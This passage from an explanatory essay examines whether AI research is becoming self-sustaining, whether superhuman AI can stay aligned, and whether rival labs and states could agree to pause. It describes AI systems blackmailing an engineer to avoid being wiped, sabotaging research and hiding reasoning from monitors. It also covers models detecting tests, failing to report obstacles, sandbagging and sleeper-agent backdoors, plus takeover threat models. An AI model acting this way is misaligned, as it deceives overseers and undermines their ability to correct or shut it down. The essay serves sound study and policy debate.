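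Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount either. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, one participant said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. If easier coding mostly lets people try their weaker ideas, code output can rise sharply while discoveries barely increase.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, one of the lab's leaders, Koray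 Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which would fit the October report. If the claim was stronger, either something changed within weeks or one of the accounts was wrong.

Outside the labs, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November, reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and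 miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious weakness in a researcher that has to decide what to try next.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because METR measured well-specified tasks while Epoch AI tested work that depends on judgement. Epoch had earlier found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress might have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. There is good evidence that AI has accelerated the part of AI research that a computer can score. The main unresolved question is how much of AI research that part makes up.

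### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's ability to improve itself is most of what matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 and concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. However, AI research has measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. An AI that learned to improve such scores could produce methods that work far more widely. The transformer, for example, was designed to translate text but later proved good at generating images.

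Patel therefore expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting system would be able to do most things, including many that nobody had trained its predecessors to do.

Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is defining a measure that a model can't game and building the data and environments behind it. Patel answered with a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pretraining, the stage in which models learn from huge amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning. This is a good answer for pretraining but a less convincing one for the long, open-ended tasks on which Epoch's models did badly, because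 filtering data can't teach a model which of its findings are important.

Ege Erdil, who led the 2024 study of *r*, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Forecasters who extrapolate from the labs' own data arrive at much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which Epoch's results give reason to doubt.

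The disagreement affects policy less than the ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 suggests. If governments need two years to build equipment that can verify a pause, a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 is already a strong reason to start. Erdil's later median date is a better argument against measures that would sacrifice large benefits if the explosion never came, such as a long ban.

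### What people would lose

Good's argument concerns what machines could build, so it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop them if AI research became self-sustaining. People would probably lose some means of control and keep others.

The most certain loss is time to make decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the discoveries made from 1925 to 2025 are compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy wrote of the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Because people would not speed up along with technology, the effect would be the same as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.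 AI advisers could help, but a president with twenty minutes to decide may have to trust advice that nobody has time to check.

People could also stop understanding the AI systems they run. Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If one generation of AI designs the next, finding a flaw might mean tracing it through several generations of work that no human has read. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes how a misaligned agent could exploit this by falsifying a safety experiment, slipping bugs into code or planting dangerous goals in synthetic training data. It compares a subtle takeover of a lab's servers to Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. An agent could do these things without being superintelligent if people had stopped checking its work closely.

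Competition might also stop acting as a check. If the leading lab worked at ten times the pace of a rival six months behind, then after a year it would be nine and a half years ahead at the rival's pace. No rival could then expose or counterbalance the lab if it made a mistake, and its own government might not know how far ahead it was. Theft of the technology could close the gap quickly, but the thief would have even less reason to be careful.

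But people would still own the chips, power stations and buildings. After the threshold, researchers could no longer halt progress by refusing to work, but whoever owns the data centres could still switch them off, and so could an electricity company or a government. OpenAI did this on a small scale after the Hugging Face hack, and the agents did not prevent it. By its own account, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back under tighter restrictions.

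But a switch is useful only if somebody notices a reason to use it, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. At ten times today's pace, two weeks would bring about five months of progress. The owner must also be willing to stop, which is harder once customers, investors and the army depend on the system. Better software also weakens physical control, as it would a compute cap. After the ten doublings in the feedback model, a job that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 100, few enough for a thief or an escaped AI to run without attracting attention.

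Crossing the self-improvement threshold and losing control are different events. AI could improve itself for years inside data centres that people could still shut down, if they monitored it well and limits on compute kept the pace manageable. People could also lose control of systems that were nowhere near improving themselves, by giving them too much authority over infrastructure or weapons. Once AI crossed the threshold, every remaining safeguard would have to work faster than before or it would fail.

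### Two thresholds for autonomous research

At a two-day workshop in 2025, 20 participants from academia, industry, government and civil society in several countries discussed the risks of autonomous AI research and drew a similar distinction. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* records the two thresholds on which they broadly agreed.

A lab crosses the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. METR's figures allow a rough check. If Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 without AI's contribution to the recent acceleration, the loss is 40%. Laying off half its researchers would reduce its pace by 50% if research grew in proportion to their number, but only by about 29% if it grew with the square root of their number. Anthropic may therefore have reached this threshold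 already, though METR's 80% is a guess and the effect of layoffs on research is just as uncertain.

The second threshold is much higher. To cross it, AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Under this definition, the agents can use up to 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training, an amount only the owners of the largest data centres could supply. The participants were highly uncertain whether AI would ever cross this threshold.

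Before then, they wanted labs to tell their home governments quickly about dangerous abilities that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including in models used only inside the company. When they met, American and British government institutes tested models only before release. They also wanted security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the software and to stop AI systems from copying it out themselves. A stolen model that could improve itself might be harmless when stolen and extremely dangerous a year later. Most of these measures would take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that waited until it had clearly crossed a threshold would be too late.

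### Measurements that would settle more

The best single test for self-sustaining acceleration would be whether progress keeps accelerating when staff and compute stay the same. Labs keep adding both, so nobody can observe this directly, but labs could publish enough data for others to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models, how they split research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. OpenAI has reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of labs' research spending goes to running AI.

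*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing the models instead. Each system helps build a successor, and researchers then measure whether that successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. One such gain proves little, because recursive self-improvement requires the gains to continue through a sequence of systems. In a growth spurt, they would shrink after a generation or two.

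| What to measure | Evidence in late 2026 | Sign that the threshold is near or passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per point of AI ability | About 9%, and rising | 15% or more over several models |
| Pace of progress after allowing for added staff and compute | About double at Anthropic, before a full adjustment | It keeps rising from year to year |
| Human help with long research tasks | Needed in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Agents finish projects of several weeks without help |
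| Who decides what to research | People, at every lab that has reported | Agents choose projects, and people rarely overrule them |
| Time to notice agents breaking the rules | Nearly two weeks at OpenAI in July | Models improve substantially before anyone notices |

The last measure is the most useful guide to control, and labs can improve it before economists settle the value of *r*. A faster pace of research is less dangerous if a lab can detect rogue agents within minutes and stop them. But if detection still takes two weeks when research runs ten times as fast, the lab may not find out until the agents have trained a successor.

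## Whether AI that surpasses people can be kept aligned

Fast detection lets people stop a model that breaks the rules, but only while they can still recognise a violation and overrule the model. Once AI surpasses people, safety depends increasingly on what the system is trying to do. Researchers disagree widely about whether anyone can control that. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is only a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

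### Goals nobody chose

MIRI argues that an AI capable of long, difficult work, such as running a research programme for a year, would have to be persistent in getting round obstacles, and that these would include people trying to retrain it or switch it off. Bensinger and colleagues compare such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but finds another way to win whatever its opponent does.

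Developers can't write a safe goal directly into such a system. They train it by rewarding good outputs, and many different goals could produce the same ones. Researchers therefore divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that goal and not another that earned the same rewards. Bensinger and colleagues consider inner alignment the more basic problem, because choosing the right goal achieves little if nobody can instil it. Their example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food.

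Power helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would probably come into conflict with people. A system too weak to seize power has good reason to behave well whether or not it shares its makers' aims, so its good behavior is little evidence of what it would do once it could. Engineers usually correct mistakes by trial and error, but the first informative test of such a system may be one where people would not survive a failure.

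The evolution analogy understates how much control developers have. They can inspect a model, choose what it learns from and retrain it on better examples, while evolution could do nothing comparable with brains. Bensinger and colleagues concede that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. They also argue that most possible goals would be bad for people, but training does not pick goals at random. A model that has learned from human writing already has concepts of honesty and harm, a point close to Amodei's reply to the pessimists.

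The argument about the first test is harder to answer, because it applies even if bad goals are fairly unlikely. A commenter who replied to Bensinger and colleagues thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AI near human level before it became obviously superintelligent. Researchers could spend those years studying systems that could deceive people but not take over. They would still have to trust a more powerful system eventually, but they would know much more about how such systems fail.

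### Is control impossible in principle?

MIRI thinks that people could align a superintelligence some day, with much better science. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no science would be enough. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no system can follow every order. He also cites results from the theory of computation, including Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. If safety is such a property, nobody can build a checker that correctly decides whether any given program is safe.

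Both points are correct, but they prove less than Yampolskiy concludes. Nobody needs an AI that follows self-contradictory orders. Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, so it rules out the attractive plan of building whatever performs best and then running it through a checker that is never wrong. But engineers can still design a more limited program so that they can prove things about it, as they have done for small operating systems.

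Yampolskiy also argues that a system making enormous numbers of decisions will eventually make a fatal one, however rarely it errs. This is true if the risk stays constant, just as a fixed yearly risk of collapse would eventually end any treaty. But a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to no more than 2% over all time. Whether the risk would fall like this, perhaps because aligned AIs helped to reduce it, is an empirical question that a proof of impossibility can't settle.

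### Success without dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The following year, Holden Karnofsky argued that "success without dignity" was possible. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the alignment field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

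Karnofsky was writing mainly about AI at roughly human level, for which he thought fairly simple measures might work. Developers could train some AIs to point out dangers in others, and people could investigate a random sample of the warnings in depth. Developers could also try hard to provoke bad behaviour before release, and perhaps train models on their own internal states. If these measures worked, aligned AIs would greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could help with the harder problems that came later.

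Karnofsky's optimism depended partly on how labs trained models in 2023. The best models had learned almost everything by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. Labs seldom rewarded a model based only on the outcome of a long task. Karnofsky thought that such rewards would leave much more room for training models to deceive, and he guessed that labs would use them more. Labs were doing so by 2026, when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* that labs had "really started scaling" this kind of training.

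Christiano describes how alignment could fail. A model learns to succeed by any means, including ones its developers didn't intend. The developers penalise the bad behaviour they find, but this may only teach the model to avoid penalties. One of the surest ways to avoid them is to stop people from noticing the behaviour, or from being able to retrain the model afterwards. Christiano thinks a model that tries to take over a government for a reward would be more capable than one that hacks Hugging Face for the same reason, but not conceptually different.

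Karnofsky's assumption that a basic system of audits might be enough to stop human-level AI from fooling its supervisors now looks doubtful too. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that models already detect when people are testing them and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Karnofsky's hope that models would absorb useful human concepts from text has fared better. Anthropic's experiments since then have given it some direct support.

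### What the experiments found

Kutasov and colleagues studied unethical behavior in earlier Claude models. In one fictional test, a model learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Two other tests let the model sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, with the size of each set measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

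| Extra training | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The result for advice is the most interesting because those conversations looked least like the tests. The person faced the dilemma, and the AI only helped them think it through. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit, where training directly on the dilemmas helped little. The quality of the reasoning was essential. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the rate of unethical choices rose to 19%.

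In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, so it treats the test as the opening of a drama and behaves as AIs in fiction often do. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

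This is good evidence against the view that training can change only the behaviour it directly rewards, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because the experiments used small and medium-sized models in fictional settings. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, which is the failure that worries Christiano most.

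In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values even when their alignment training was identical. Developers can use this to improve how a model generalises, but it also confirms part of MIRI's argument by showing that the same training in good behaviour is compatible with more than one set of values.

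Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are less encouraging about the usual results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found that most of the obvious ones did badly, but it suggests that their best result is not yet typical.

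OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November gave mixed results too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reported more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

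Those two findings make all the good scores harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a measured misalignment rate of 0%, but the same doubt applied to that score because the model could also sometimes recognise tests. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could.

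A good score is more reassuring the less often a deceptive model would get it. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is hiding a bad goal, and that an honest model always passes the test. If a deceptive model passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 50% to 47%. If it passes only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. To find out how often deceptive models pass, researchers need to build some on purpose and see how many the test catches. Anthropic built such models for its 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, and Bensinger and colleagues note that the models hid their secret instructions during evaluations.

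### Asking AIs to solve the problem

Many researchers expect AI to do most of the remaining alignment work. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when it gave a new team a fifth of the compute it had secured so far and a deadline of mid-2027. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would train an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, but Plan A depends on a version of the same idea.

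The plan to have AIs do alignment research looks circular. People would need the AIs because the problem is too hard or too urgent for human researchers, but then they might be unable to judge the AIs' answers. If they can't, they have to trust the AIs, and whether AIs can be trusted is the problem the research is meant to solve.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* partly answers the worry that training will produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn good scores. It argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. An AI that does research has to work honestly on the tasks people give it, but it doesn't need values that would make it a good ruler of the world. Similarly, builders who care only about their pay can build a sound house if someone competent inspects it.

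Much then depends on how well reviewers catch flaws. Suppose half of the AIs' proposals contain a subtle flaw, and reviewers approve every sound one. If they catch 90% of the flawed proposals, about 9% of those they approve will be flawed, and if they catch only half, that share rises to a third. The AIs needn't be malicious, because a system that learns from reviewers' approval will get better at producing whatever reviewers approve.

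Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents shows both the promise and the limits of the plan. The agents far outdid two human researchers on an alignment problem, but their work could be scored against correct answers, which nobody has for aligning a superintelligence. Christiano thinks AI work on strategy and concepts may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. He also fears that people won't be able to tell an AI that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

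Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical of the whole approach. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a misaligned AI clever enough to redesign itself with good values would probably see through an attempt to trick it into doing so. They are right about that version, but most labs have a more ordinary process in mind, in which each generation of AI helps people check and train the next. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives ten of them is about 90%. At 95% per handover, it falls to about 60%. People might notice and repair an early failure, but a late one could come after they had lost the ability to do either.

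It is safest to start with research that is hard to do but easy to check. For example, one team could plant a hidden goal in a model and ask AIs to find it. The team would know the answer, so it could check the AIs' findings without having to trust them.

### An AI that won't improve itself

An AI that improved itself would face its own alignment problem, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this could deter it from doing so. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI might take apart the first one's hardware for the metal. Copying the first AI's instructions into the new one wouldn't solve this, because training may have given the first AI goals that differ from its instructions. It would have to find those goals in its own network and transfer them, which human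 researchers can't yet do.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the danger of doing so, and solving alignment. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the danger might go ahead blindly, while one that had already solved alignment could go ahead safely. Salib thinks an AI would more likely understand the danger before it could solve alignment, and would therefore avoid improving itself. If so, an intelligence explosion is less likely than most people who worry about one assume.

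Critics have raised several objections:

- An AI could become much more powerful without building a new mind, by running more copies of itself, getting faster chips or training narrow programs as tools. It could limit the danger from copies by deleting each one after a short task.
- Labs decide whether to build the next model, and they already use current models to help. They could retrain one that refused.
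- If 99 AIs in 100 refused to build a successor, the remaining one might still do it. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at making binding agreements with one another.

The risk may also be worth taking for an AI that doesn't expect its goals to survive anyway. If it thinks its developers will replace it next year, even a successor with a 20% chance of sharing those goals could be an improvement.

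Salib's argument is strongest for those who think alignment is extremely hard, because a capable AI would then have the most to fear from a successor. Its main weakness is that labs would keep building successors whatever their models preferred. Still, a model that openly declined to help because it couldn't vouch for its successor would give its developers a strong reason to stop. If it quietly did poor work instead, it would be sabotaging the research in a way that observers might mistake for ordinary failure.

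### Personal estimates

Several prominent researchers have put numbers on the danger. These are judgements about different events over different periods, so they are hard to compare.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Human extinction, without aggressive action by governments | Not specified | Above 90% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
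| Christiano | AI takeover, if labs don't take proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Above 10% |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in control and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the President, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require many people to die, but he considers that reasonably likely, according to the lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He gave the one-year figure in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), and EconoTimes reported the three-year figure in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen.

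His numbers imply that much of the danger comes from haste. He told Patel that if labs don't slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of a takeover is well above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must put the chance that one built so soon would take over at well above 30%. That is higher than the 20–30% chance he gives of existing methods breaking down. In reply to a reader of his ARC post, he explained the gap by saying that labs may apply existing methods too badly to prevent a takeover, even if the methods are good enough in principle.

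Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also worries mainly about future systems. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% but judged current risks to be low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). A year earlier, he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned". He said that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median person would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude.

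In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to all such figures. He argues that a percentage from a lab's alignment lead gives the public a false impression of expertise, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton's estimates support the complaint. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and saying on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. But governments have to decide whether to act, and refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make that decision easier. The numbers are most useful for finding out why people disagree. Christiano and MIRI, for instance, differ mainly about how far present methods can go.

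### What would change their minds

Good behaviour in tests should not change MIRI's view much, since its researchers expect a deceptive superintelligence to behave well in tests too. That makes the view hard to refute, but not wrong. They would have more reason to reconsider if a theory predicted how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations, and its predictions kept coming true as models grew more capable.

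ARC is trying to build something like this. Mathematicians and physicists can usually explain a surprising result of a computation if they study it for long enough, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. Researchers can give GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but they can't work out the number beforehand by analysing the network. If ARC learned to make such predictions automatically, it might be able to tell, for example, that a model is honest only when it believes it is in training. ARC could then train the model against the cause of that behaviour.

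Christiano, who leads ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Success would be a strong reason for optimism, but failure should change few people's minds, since even Christiano thinks it is more likely.

Optimists should worry if the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* worked less well on larger models, or if heavier outcome-based training eroded their effects. It would be worse if researchers found that a model had passed every audit while hiding a goal that nobody had deliberately trained into it.

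Labs already have some evidence that could change minds on both sides. A critic of Christiano's post claimed that the recent hacking incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all the leading models, although the labs had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is true, alignment techniques have so far done little to prevent one of the most serious kinds of real misbehaviour. Labs could test the claim by publishing the number of such incidents per million hours of agent work and how they looked for them. A much lower rate at the labs that train hardest for alignment would be evidence that the training works in real use.

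## Whether rivals can agree to wait and check each other

A lab that doubts its own alignment methods may still press ahead because it expects its rivals to. Governments reason the same way, as Bessent did when he said that America could not pause because China would not. This is the most common fatalist argument against a slowdown. It is correct in some situations, but in others the rivals would wait if they expected each other to.

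### When waiting pays

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race or wait, and each scores the four possible results from 0 to 4.

| One side | The other side | First side's score if winning is a prize | First side's score if the winner may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Waits | 4 | 2 |
| Waits | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

If winning the race benefits the winner, the fatalist is right that both sides will race. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore end up with 1, though each would get 3 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because even a side certain that its rival would wait would do better by racing.

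The result changes if each side fears losing control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Let *p* be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting then scores 3*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Waiting is better when *p* is above one half. If both sides wait, neither has a reason to change, but the same is true if both race, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

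Shared knowledge can help in this second situation. If both governments fear losing control but each thinks the other is only 40% likely to wait, both will race. Exchanging information that raised both estimates to 60% would stop them. Shared knowledge does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. It is also hard to establish through statements alone, because a government that still saw a prize in winning the race would have reason to claim to be afraid, so that its rival would wait.

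Inspection helps in both situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a cheat who is caught in time ends up in an ordinary race, worth 1. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *d*, cheating scores 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is below 3 when *d* is above one third. That is a modest requirement, but it rises with the value of winning alone. If that were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch 78% of cheats. In the second situation, early warning makes misplaced trust less harmful. If it raises the score for waiting while the rival races from 0 to 0.5, waiting is the better choice once the rival is one-third likely to wait.

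### The flammable house

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analysed the decision to start recursive self-improvement in a similar way. Each player gains 1 by starting, and a process that either player starts does expected damage *r* to both. Conitzer works through examples in which *r* is 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2. The same algebra gives the whole pattern:

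| Expected damage *r* | If a second process doubles the damage | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Waiting always pays | Waiting pays only with enough trust |

When the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own score by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is above 1, starting leaves a player worse off even without a rival. The prisoner's dilemma that people in the debate often assume applies only in the range between these cases.

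The right-hand column fits a danger that a single process can trigger. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house whose walls may be extremely flammable. If the walls are flammable, one candle will burn the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour already lights candles loses nothing by lighting some too. Yet neither would light one if they lived there alone. Conitzer thinks people could reach such an absurd position only gradually, by burning tiny candles for years and keeping the habit when shops began to sell only large ones. Labs that have raced to release ordinary models may likewise keep racing into self-improvement.

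In this version, a player should wait if the chance that the other waits is above 1/*r*. This threshold is 67% when *r* is 3/2 but only 10% when *r* is 10. The greater the danger, the less a player needs to trust the other in order to wait, so "someone will do it anyway" is a poor excuse for a lab leader who believes the danger is enormous.

The size of the danger partly determines which column applies. If two independent processes each have a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%, nearly the sum of the two risks. If each has a 90% chance, adding the second process raises the total only from 90% to 99%.

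The model leaves out the fear of being dominated. Suppose a state loses a further 1 if it waits while its rival starts. At *r* = 3/2, it must then be 80% confident that its rival will also wait, up from 67%, before waiting is the better choice. The two players also have to agree roughly on *r*, and Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate it.

An exercise at a workshop in October 2026 supports that doubt. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI, which ran the workshop, asked Conitzer's group to list the conditions under which starting self-improvement would make sense. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Negotiators might likewise agree to stop without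 agreeing on when to start again.

### The threat of sabotage

A government that cannot trust its rival could instead make the race harder to win, by threatening to wreck any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the great powers to do this, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, so its rivals would rather attack the project than wait. They would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres, giving the other side a chance to back down at each step.

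Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states already have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Frontier training takes billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and most labs have weak security. Under Plan A, countries agree by treaty to make their data centres easy to destroy. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence Hendrycks and Khoja support, can begin without a treaty, though they hope that states under threat would come to accept inspections. The main red line they propose is fully automated AI research.

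Critics doubt that a rival could see anyone cross that line. Labs hand over research gradually, so there may be no day when a foreign government could say that automation was complete. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could estimate the company's pace only roughly, and spies would have less information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the central objection to MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is circular, because states would use threats to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to make the threats.

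Sabotage might also achieve too little. A lab whose training run is corrupted can go back to the last good copy of its model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, a determined state will accept the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

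Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state threatened with an attack on its AI programme may as well defy the threat, since it would lose the programme by giving in anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable case that the threat would slow a rival down, but slowing a rival achieves much less than deterring it.

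Their reply on red lines is stronger. The United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has tested the threshold by taking down its power grid. They also say that in most forecasts, self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But a gradual change in how a lab does research is harder to notice than an attack on a power grid.

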